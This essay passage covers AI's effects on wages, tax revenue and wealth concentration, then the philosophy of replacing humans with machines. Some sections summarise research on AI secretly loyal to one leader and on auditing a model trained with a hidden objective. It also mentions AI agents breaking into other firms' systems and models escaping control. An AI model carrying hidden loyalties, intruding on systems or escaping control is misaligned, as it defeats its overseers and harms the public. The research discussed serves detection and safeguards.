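in units of today's national income, compared with about 0.5 now. Total pay would double, although labour's share had fallen from half to a tenth. If people spent only 1 per cent of their income this way, total pay would fall by 80 per cent. Nobody knows what the real share would be.

Tabarrok gives a reason to expect fairly large demand for human work. When a technology makes something almost free, people spend the savings on whatever is still expensive. Google made research much cheaper, and people spent the gains on things like restaurants and healthcare. He also expects rich people to buy handmade goods for status, since few others can afford them.

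Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth so much. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired, or would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor. He is persuasive about medicine, where people mainly want to get well. His argument is weaker for an old man in a care home who wants a visitor. The man values the visit partly because someone with other things to do chose to spend the afternoon with him, and a machine that can talk to a million people at once gives up almost nothing to be there. Care may also provide more jobs than work that depends on fame, since a carer can sit with only a few people while millions can watch the same chess champion.

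Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" to mean jobs that society keeps for humans after machines can do them, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. They warn that humans may not keep these jobs. If AI judges proved much fairer, it would be hard to defend letting humans judge defendants, and people might be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. Customers who want humans would need reliable labels. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

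### What American figures show in late 2026

Full automation would eventually show up in figures on jobs and pay, but the latest American figures are hard to interpret. Reuters' *US suffers surprise job losses in November, unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, and that new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in 57 years. The rate fell mostly because people left the labour force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that 178,000 people left while employers cut 6,000 jobs, and that hourly wages had risen 3 per cent in a year, the smallest gain in almost six years. Retirements and immigration controls have made workers scarcer, which can keep unemployment low even when companies are hiring little.

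Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that this count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But the count could also be too high, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting that sales are poor. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas varies too much from month to month to reflect only what the technology can do. The firm counted 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November (International Business Times UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026).

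Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would predict. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they don't cancel out the layoffs, since an out-of-work graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries found little effect on jobs overall. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026), 11 per cent of firms that used AI had cut staff in the past year, against 12 per cent of those that didn't, and 39 per cent of the AI users had added staff. That may be because growing firms are more likely to buy AI. Some occupations have done much worse. Employment in American call centres, for example, is 39 per cent below its trend.

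Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they total less than half. The fall is consistent with both models, but the share peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970, long before AI could do much office work. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* lists other causes, including globalisation, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Part of the fall is due to accounting, because the earnings of many law and hedge-fund partners are counted as profits. AI has probably contributed recently through the huge profits of technology companies, which employ relatively few people.

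Today's job market can't confirm or refute a claim about full automation, because machines can't yet do everything and only a quarter of American workplaces use AI. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise at first both under business as usual and in the baseline AGI scenario, so a healthy job market now is consistent with either. In Restrepo's model, high wages don't always mean that workers are safe. If the pace of automation depends on better algorithms, workers whose skills AI can't yet replace may earn a premium until a breakthrough lets AI replace them, and then their pay drops suddenly.

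The figures also come from a boom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers because of automation, so the next recession may be more informative. Pay in jobs that AI can already do from start to finish would be a more direct test. If it fell towards the cost of the AI, that cost would be limiting wages as the models predict. If customers kept paying much more for a person, demand for human work would be stronger than Restrepo expects.

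## Who gains when few people control the machines

If the cost of AI comes to limit wages, customers may get some of the money employers save through lower prices, and the rest will go to whoever owns the machines, the chips and the land under the data centres. A bookkeeper with no savings could become economically obsolete while their employer grew richer, so a forecast that "humans" will become obsolete doesn't identify which people would lose out.

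In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how AI could replace the staff of a large company. The company first stops hiring beginners because AI does their work for less. As the systems improve, it dismisses junior staff and then managers, until only the top executives are left to direct the AI. In the last stage, which they admit is speculative, the board replaces the chief executive too. The shareholders remain because their position doesn't depend on being good at a job.

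### Governments that don't need workers

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine think governments invest in people largely because they need taxpayers. If machines did the work, governments would spend money on schools without getting any back in taxes. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody in power would have a financial reason to pay for them.

They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than comparable countries with varied economies. The ruler of an oil state can pay for an army and a palace without taxing wages.

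The United States is in nearly the opposite position. About three quarters of its federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. Price and Suresh's RAND report, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2026), gives 84 per cent for 2024, and CBPP's *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?* has much the same total for 2025. Those figures include all individual income tax, some of which people pay on dividends and capital gains. A narrower measure is tax withheld at source, mostly from pay, which made up 67 per cent of federal receipts between October and April, based on figures in CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). The American government therefore depends on work roughly as much as the Saudi government depends on oil, which provides about 75 per cent of Saudi revenue.

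An oil state has another source of money, so losing that revenue would not turn the United States into one. In Price and Suresh's simulations, corporate taxes would have to roughly double to replace the lost taxes on labour, even if AI companies kept most of the former wages as profit. If competition made AI cheap, there would be little profit to tax, and falling prices could reduce receipts further. The government would then be short of money and still dependent on its citizens. It could make up the shortfall by taxing AI companies heavily, but that would give it a strong reason to keep them happy.

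*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base is not in danger. The tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell steeply and stayed low for years, and ITIF expects displaced workers to find other jobs. That may be right for the next few years, but it doesn't answer Drago and Laine, who are discussing machines that could do those other jobs too.

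### What oil states show

Research on the resource curse supports part of the parallel. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed this research in 2015 and concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power longer, increase some kinds of corruption, and help set off violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries. These findings are stronger evidence that oil helps existing dictators stay in power than that it destroys democracies.

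Even the link with dictatorship is in dispute. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries back to 1800 and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross argued in 2014 that oil began to favor authoritarian rule only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the effect depends heavily on who collects the money, and an AI industry that paid little tax would give a government less independence from its citizens than a state-owned one would.

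Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This finding fits Norway's experience and is encouraging for other countries that are already democratic when advanced AI arrives.

Dictatorships also differ in how widely they share resource wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but worry that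 AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that threat. No oil state has had such machines yet, so the history of these states can't show how a ruler who had them would behave.

### Armies that obey one person

In the past, new weapons changed how many people a ruler needed. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantry armies, and power spread more widely. Robot soldiers could reverse that change if a few people commanded them.

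*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI might enable a coup, even in an established democracy. It considers AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as military planning, persuasion and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators now rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or warn the public. A head of state could press for military AI that puts the leader's commands above the law, and could use rivalry with other countries as an excuse to deploy it quickly.

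An AI could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public. Davidson and colleagues think the heads of AI companies pose the greatest risk of this. If AI systems did most of a company's research, its chief executive could have them build the same hidden loyalty into each new generation of AI without any other human knowing.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves for security or productivity reasons, which would give them far better advice and weapons than anyone who tried to stop them.

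Solving alignment would not remove these dangers, because an AI's makers could align it with the person planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues show how a coup could become easier, but they do not estimate how many leaders would attempt one, so their report does not establish how likely a coup is.

They propose safeguards against each risk. Companies should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Governments should buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to carry out a coup. Companies should tell outsiders what their models can do and share the strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Governments should avoid putting all advanced AI into one central project.

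Auditors would have to look for hidden loyalties, and some evidence suggests they could find them. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment is a good argument for giving auditors full access, though a chief executive with superhuman help might hide a loyalty much better than the researchers hid their objective. Scott Alexander's AI guardian, an army that would refuse to join a coup, would need the same kind of audit.

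A determined leader could also abolish the safeguards on the way to power. Davidson and colleagues accept this but point out that some safeguards, such as contracts between companies and the government, need more than one party's consent to change. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that safeguards would make such opportunities rarer.

### Wealth without wages

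Ownership could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would lead to this unless governments prevented it. Trammell is an economist at the research institute Epoch, and Patel is the podcaster who interviewed Richard Sutton.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A hammer needs a worker to use it, so when the rich bought more tools, each extra tool earned less and workers became more valuable. Saving by the rich therefore raised wages. If robots could use the tools, this process would stop limiting inequality.

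Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital, the income Gini would rise to at least the wealth Gini. It would probably go higher, because about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

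Inequality could then keep growing. Suppose one family has 100 times as much wealth as another, and its fortune grows by 12 per cent a year while the poorer family's grows by 8 per cent. After 50 years the ratio is

100 × (1.12 / 1.08)⁵⁰ ≈ 616.

Today a child of the poorer family might close some of the gap by earning a high salary, but nobody could do that under full automation.

Poor countries would also lose their best way of catching up. They have grown quickly by importing equipment and making better use of underemployed workers, but that would not work if those workers were no longer worth employing. Natural resources would be a weak substitute because they earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

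Trammell and Patel conclude that a high, progressive and global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because owners could build their next robot factory wherever taxes were lowest. A low-tax country would have twice as much capital as its neighbour after around a decade of such moves if capital earned 5 per cent a year, but after one year if it earned 100 per cent.

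The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share of income could fall a long way without approaching zero. It would approach zero only if machines replaced people perfectly at everything or capital kept growing forever. Investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers the machines' loss in value plus a reward for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year because better hardware comes out, and investors want another 3 per cent, new machines must earn 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. Fast progress makes machines more useful but also obsolete sooner.

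Albrecht also thinks a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means investments must earn 8 per cent before tax. People then build fewer machines, and the workers who would have used them earn less. Making the tax global wouldn't prevent this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

His warning matters most during the transition, when most people still live on wages. It has less force afterward, because a tax can't lower pay that people no longer receive. He also quickly sets aside perfect replacement, though it is close to what Trammell and Patel mean by full automation. They accept that the tax would slow growth but think greater equality would be worth it. The economist Basil Halperin has pointed out that a tax on land or consumption would slow growth less. However, a flat tax on consumption would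 leave ownership as concentrated as before.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, gave a different reply when Patel interviewed him with Trammell in June 2026. He thinks demand for specifically human work may keep labour's share of income high. In one of his experiments, people offered more real money for a unique art print if they believed a person, not an AI, had made it. When they heard that there were 500 copies, their offers for the human's print fell a lot, while their offers for the AI's did not change. They seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist.

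Trammell answered that machines will keep giving people new things to buy. A Mongolian long ago might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, yogurt and tents, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented more things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. Imas agreed that this could happen but said economists lack the data to tell whether it will, which is probably the fairest summary of the dispute.

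### Enhancement for those who can pay

People who hope to keep up by merging with machines or improving their bodies would also need money. In 2004 *Foreign Policy* magazine asked several thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He thought it might first undermine equality. In his view, equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people turned themselves into something superior, they might claim superior rights, and people in poor countries would be least able to do the same.

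Nick Bostrom replied that equal rights don't depend on such an essence. Societies already give the same rights to people with very different abilities, and have extended them to groups they once excluded. This reply addresses Fukuyama's claim about what justifies equality, but not his fear about what powerful people would do, because those extensions usually came after long struggles in which the excluded could strike, fight or withhold taxes.

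Transhumanists usually answer the problem of access by arguing that prices fall. Ray Kurzweil often points out that only the rich could afford early mobile phones, which hardly worked, and that billions of people now own much better ones. He expects enhancements to follow the same path.

Medical technologies have a mixed record on price. A year of combination HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 in 2000, and within a year the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered them for about $350. That supports Kurzweil, but the price fell because of generic competition and political pressure, and millions of Africans died before they could get treatment. IVF has been available since 1978, yet one cycle in the United States still costs well over $10,000, partly because it takes so much skilled work. The American price of insulin, a drug from the 1920s, roughly tripled between 2002 and 2013.

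If an enhancement cost $1 million and its price fell by 30 per cent a year, it would reach $10,000 in about 13 years. At 5 per cent a year, it would take about 90. Even a 13-year wait could leave later users behind if the enhancement helped its first users earn more and buy the next one. AI might make surgery and gene therapy much cheaper by doing the skilled work, but the same automation would take away the wages that most people would use to pay for them.

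The Nation predicts that tech oligarchs will upload their minds and never let ordinary people do the same. That seems too confident, because companies usually make more money by selling to everyone. But The Nation also asks who will own the computers that run digital minds. If an uploaded person couldn't pay the owner, the owner could switch them off.

### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

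In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology doesn't automatically enrich everyone. Wages in Britain hardly rose for decades after the Industrial Revolution began, until workers gained political power and companies adopted technologies that created new work as well as replacing old work. Acemoglu and Johnson think that a small group of entrepreneurs and investors now chooses the direction of AI, and that this group benefits when people see its choices as inevitable.

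One way to test Acemoglu and Johnson's theory is to check whether the people who call these technologies inevitable profit from them. The founders of Mechanize fit the theory well, since they say full automation is coming whatever people do, and they sell automation. Samuel Butler and Theodore Kaczynski do not fit it, since they dreaded machines and owned no share in them. The heads of AI companies fit it less well than they used to. In November 2026, Meta's Alexandr Wang denied that superintelligence is inevitable while working to build it. Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that executives change their message when the public gets angry, but if executives benefit from both messages, neither is evidence for the theory.

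Congress influences how far companies automate through the tax rates it chooses. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes took at least a quarter of what labour earned, but only about 5 per cent of what equipment and software earned after the tax cuts of 2017. This gap encourages companies to replace workers even when a machine is barely better. Johnson has since called a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

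The same estimates suggest that the choice has limits. Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best one in the model would have raised employment by about 4 per cent and labour's share of income by less than one percentage point. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep human work essential forever by steering technology. Acemoglu and Johnson have good support for their claim that people can influence how fast automation happens and what it does first, but they have shown much less about whether people could keep directing it once machines could do everything.

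### What each remedy leaves in people's hands

Most proposals for sharing the gains from AI would make people richer than they would otherwise be. They differ more in what people would control and how easily someone could take it away.

| Remedy | What people would hold | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | An income | A change of government policy |
| Shares in capital | Property that pays an income | Seizure, bad investments, or people selling their shares |
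| Open models | Software they can run themselves | Lack of chips and electricity |
| Public ownership | A claim on profits through the state | Whoever controls the state |
| Democratic oversight of laboratories | A say in what companies build | Weak laws, or companies too powerful to obey them |

Cash is the quickest to arrange because a government could start paying it as soon as a law passed. Imas, like Kulveit and colleagues, worries that it would leave people dependent on the state. Alaska has paid its residents a very popular yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. People in a fully automated economy could not make up for such a cut by working, as Alaskans could.

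Shares would give people property rights, which governments usually find harder to cancel than payments. Imas points out that the shares would take time to produce an income and that the government might pick the wrong companies. Trammell suggests that the government use a broad tax to buy shares across the market and give them to everyone. To receive $40,000 a year, a person would need $800,000 in shares at a 5 per cent return, or $200,000 at 20 per cent.

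People can also sell what they own. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply. A few businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry, partly through later deals with the government. Trammell and Patel suggest that the law might have to limit how quickly people can spend their capital, because in an automated economy a family that sold everything could never earn it back.

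Open models are AI systems that anyone can download and run. Drago and Laine want AI that serves individual users, so that people keep some economic power. A government would also struggle to recall software that millions of people had copied. But someone running a model on a laptop couldn't compete with a company running the same model on a million chips. Open release also spreads dangerous abilities. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to share planning and strategy tools with the public where it is safe, and otherwise with a wide range of officials and auditors. Trammell and Patel note that the power to cause damage might give ordinary people some bargaining power after their labour has lost its value. That would be a dangerous way to sustain a democracy, because it would depend on citizens being able to do things such as make viruses.

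Public ownership could bring in far more money than a tax. Price and Suresh include nationalisation among the options if a few AI companies make enormous profits. Norway's oil fund was worth about $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. It mostly holds small stakes in thousands of companies, so it spreads the profits without giving the government control of any of them. A government that owned the leading AI company outright would control the machines as well as the money. Andersen and Ross's work on oil suggests that this would be dangerous in a weak democracy. It would also create the single central project that Davidson and colleagues want to avoid.

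Democratic oversight pays nobody, but it is the only one of these remedies that lets the public decide what companies may build. It also raises the question of which countries' public should decide. Dario Amodei told CBS that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, so he would prefer joint oversight by several democracies. Garrison Lovely's Obsolete quotes Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark as writing that AI is "anti-democratic" because it needs so much capital. If Clark is right, companies will tend to gain power over their overseers unless the law keeps up with them.

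The companies are also helping to write that law. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, objects that none of the summer's known incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, would have met this test. He goes too far in saying that the bill would permit smaller disasters, because harm too small to justify blocking a model can still be illegal. But the bill would override some state laws that might cover such harm. The dangers it lists are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, none of which describes a model that stays under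 control and helps its owners gain political power lawfully.

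## Would a world of machines be as good as one with people?

Plans for sharing the gains from AI assume that people should still be around to receive them. Successionists deny this, and their claim needs an answer even if nothing about the future is inevitable. People who could choose freely between a future of humans and a future of machines would still have to ask whether the machines' lives had any value, whether that value could justify ending humanity, and whether anyone had the right to decide for everyone else.

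### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that a decent humanity would arrange its own extinction. His argument has four steps:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, bias and ageing.
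3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans on the same land, energy and raw materials.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, people should let humanity die out and leave the planet's resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation might instead be smaller than the last, he suggests, and anyone who wanted natural children could still have them.

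The third step, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the argument's main moral premise. He defends it by comparing it with a principle few people deny, that it is wrong to make life much worse for future generations for the sake of a small gain now. Suppose a country burns coal for a century. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who eventually suffer from the hotter climate would never have existed without it. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off, but it still seems wrong. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Shiller infers that the country's mistake was to choose a future with less well-being over one with more. He argues that the same reasoning gives us a reason to make the future better, as well as a reason not to make it worse.

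One could reply that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Shiller thinks this distinction doesn't apply when each choice brings different people into existence, because there is no fixed group to harm or help. He is persuasive about the climate, but his principle applies only if people now alive lose little. He expects the last humans to be comfortable and to have their artificial offspring for company.

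Shiller also considers the idea that hardship gives human lives their depth. He accepts that a life without obstacles might be empty, but says that designers could include obstacles, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Another suggestion is that people should improve themselves instead of being replaced. He replies that it is probably easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be easy to fix, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

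Shiller answers people who value humanity for its diversity by arguing that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do. He adds that a few small human communities could survive for variety's sake. This is a large concession, because letting some humans survive changes the dispute from whether humanity should go extinct to how many people should remain.

Shiller says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same reason. Many readers will conclude that one of his assumptions is false, and he accepts that his argument can be read that way. He thinks critics could deny that people can build or recognise artificial minds, find something valuable in humans that no machine could replace, or hold that people owe little to future generations.

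### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Shiller suspects that most resistance to his conclusion comes from bias, and compares attachment to one's species with attachment to one's race or sex. Larry Page made the same charge in his remark to Elon Musk about speciesism. *Science and Speciesism* gives the principle behind this charge, that comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. On this view, a pig's or a machine's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a person. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize applies the principle to AI in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He considers it arbitrary to discriminate between silicon and carbon, or between deep learning and natural selection, and asks anyone who would treat AIs differently from people to give a specific ethical reason.

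The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the charge of speciesism in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice". Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) explains and defends his argument. Williams thought that people who put humans first mean simply that humans are "more important to us", and he saw nothing surprising or shameful in that. He thought that critics of speciesism mistake this for a claim that humans are more important from the point of view of the universe, but he didn't think the universe has one.

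He then challenged the critics to defend their own standard, which is usually sentience, rationality or the ability to act morally. If these qualities matter because people care about them, then humanity matters too, because people also care about it. If the critics say the qualities are "simply better", they are relying on the cosmic scale of importance that they accused everyone else of believing in.

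Williams explored this question with a story about aliens who are wiser and kinder than people and conclude that the universe would be better without human prejudices, or without humans. He thought people who judge beings only by their qualities would have trouble explaining why they shouldn't help the aliens. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the question he thought would remain: "Which side are you on?" Williams compared loyalty to one's species to loyalty to a culture that a stronger one wants to absorb, though he knew that people have often used such loyalties to excuse violence.

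Williams's comparison with culture makes his view appealing, but it also raises the main difficulty, since people need some way to tell good loyalties from bad ones. A teaching outline, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, asks why partiality to humans should need no justification when other kinds do. It adds that people can call suffering bad without appealing to the universe's point of view, just as Williams can call humans important without doing so. Williams therefore shows that his critics' values have no firmer foundation than his own, but not that their values are wrong.

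The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species membership is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom. According to Grau, he imagines people discovering that half of their neighbours had always been made of silicon. Savulescu thinks hardly anyone would care, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that Williams meant "human" in its everyday sense, and that people would still regard the silicon neighbours as human. This answers Savulescu well, but it makes Williams's view less reliable as an argument against machines. If beings made of silicon can be human in the sense that matters, robots raised in human families might one day count as human too.

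Even without Williams's argument, people could resist a superior species without bigotry. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and have hopes and dreams like ours, but he bets that even Page would side with humanity. Alexander defends siding with humanity by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens would be violating. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it did not use force.

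His argument works for any victim, so it doesn't depend on humans being special. It would equally protect peaceful machines from a human attack.

### What the living would lose

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to think that human extinction would harm people now alive, even if it came after their deaths. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living a full life, knowing that everyone else on Earth will die in a catastrophe 30 days after they do. Most people would find this horrifying, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist might see little point in looking for a cancer cure that would take fifty years.

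Some of that horror is about the deaths of friends and family, so Scheffler uses a case without those deaths, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Everyone becomes infertile, but nobody dies early. He thinks people would still despair, which suggests that the value they find in their own lives depends partly on strangers who don't yet exist. He argues that in some respects the arrival of those strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

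The infertility case is close to Shiller's proposal, in which humanity gradually dies out and nobody is harmed. If Scheffler is right, the last generations could be healthy and rich and still lose much of what made their lives worthwhile. Replacement would then be far worse for them than Shiller allows.

However, in the novel nothing comes after humanity, whereas Shiller's last humans would have successors. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could fulfil the idea of a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after our own. This is plausible for some projects. A mathematician may not care whether the people who build on a theorem have bodies, and a novelist might be content with machine readers who understood the jokes. It is less plausible for someone who wants to pass on a farm or a family religion.

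Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), argues that people also have reason to want humanity to continue because they love it, and valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. A man who loved his wife would not exchange her for someone kinder and funnier, and a better species might likewise not make up for the loss of humanity. This could be the irreplaceable value that Shiller challenged his critics to find. But it exists only because people care about humanity. If later generations felt the same love for machines, as Hans Moravec hoped, Scheffler's argument would give them less reason to preserve humanity.

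### A world with nobody in it

All this assumes that the successors would be conscious, meaning that they would have experiences. Tasting coffee or stubbing a toe feels like something, while being a pocket calculator presumably doesn't. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom returned to his idea of an advanced economy with nobody conscious to enjoy it, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Scott Alexander thinks that if consciousness disappeared from the universe forever, it might be "a total loss". Even Dan Faggella, a committed successionist, requires a worthy successor to be conscious.

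Scientists can't yet tell whether a machine has experiences. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that leading theories associate with consciousness and checked AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Some of the group refined the method in 2025.

Such a checklist is only as reliable as the theories behind it, and these disagree about whether computers could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious when it makes selected information available to all its parts at once, which software could do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large group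 of researchers, published an experiment that tested the two theories' predictions on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both.

Asking machines whether they feel anything is not much help. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, and companies then train them in how to talk about themselves, so a chatbot might claim or deny having experiences regardless of whether it has them. In a more informative test in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern that represents a particular concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that some models can partly monitor their own internal states. But a machine could do that without feeling anything, just as a car can display a warning when its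 engine is too hot.

In early 2026, Shiller and other researchers at Rethink Priorities combined evidence under many rival views of consciousness in one statistical model. They found that the evidence counted against consciousness in 2024 language models, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

A more general argument does not depend on any particular theory of consciousness. The universe is so large that it has probably produced many kinds of intelligent beings, made of different materials. It would be a remarkable coincidence if only the ones built like us were conscious. This is a reason to doubt that consciousness requires neurons, but it does not help identify which machines are conscious. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate the chance that future machines will have experiences, and the research does not justify certainty either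 way.

Consciousness may also not be the only thing that matters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), cares a great deal about it but doubts that morality should rest so heavily on present ideas of it. He imagines aliens who decide that humans don't count because human introspection lacks some feature of the aliens' own minds. Carlsmith is inclined to show some respect to any sophisticated agent with preferences, sentient or not. That is a sensible precaution with strange minds, but it would not make Bostrom's empty society a good one, since it is hard to say who gains from a satisfied preference if nobody feels anything.

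### The sum that favours the machines

Uncertainty about machine consciousness seems like a good reason to keep humans, who certainly have experiences, though people who add up expected welfare may reach the opposite conclusion. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses the possibility that, if moral standing depends on sentience, the combined interests of insects or AI systems could outweigh those of humans.

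Say that the world could hold either 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 50, or a million billion machine minds, each with a welfare of 60 if they feel anything and 0 if they don't. These figures are invented. The humans' total welfare is

10¹⁰ × 50 = 5 × 10¹¹.

If *p* is the chance that the machines feel, their expected total is

*p* × 10¹⁵ × 60 = *p* × 6 × 10¹⁶.

The machines come out ahead when

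*p* > (5 × 10¹¹) / (6 × 10¹⁶) = 1 / 120,000.

That is slightly more than the chance of tossing 17 heads in a row. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, replacing everyone would be the right choice by this calculation, even though the result would almost certainly be a world with nobody in it.

The threshold depends on a few assumptions:

| Assumption | Machines come out ahead if the chance that they feel exceeds |
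|---|---|
| The original figures | 1 in 120,000 |
| A million times as many machines | 1 in 120 billion |
| Each machine has a welfare of only 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Human welfare counts a thousand times over | 1 in 120 |
| Chances below 1 in 10,000 count as zero | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average welfare matters, and total welfare doesn't | 5 in 6 |

If we judge a world by adding up the welfare in every life, the number of machines matters far more than how good their lives are. A vast population whose lives are barely worth living can then outweigh a smaller one that is flourishing, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Judging by average welfare avoids this and makes the comparison much less favourable to machines, but it implies that a world with one ecstatic person is better than one with billions who are only slightly less happy.

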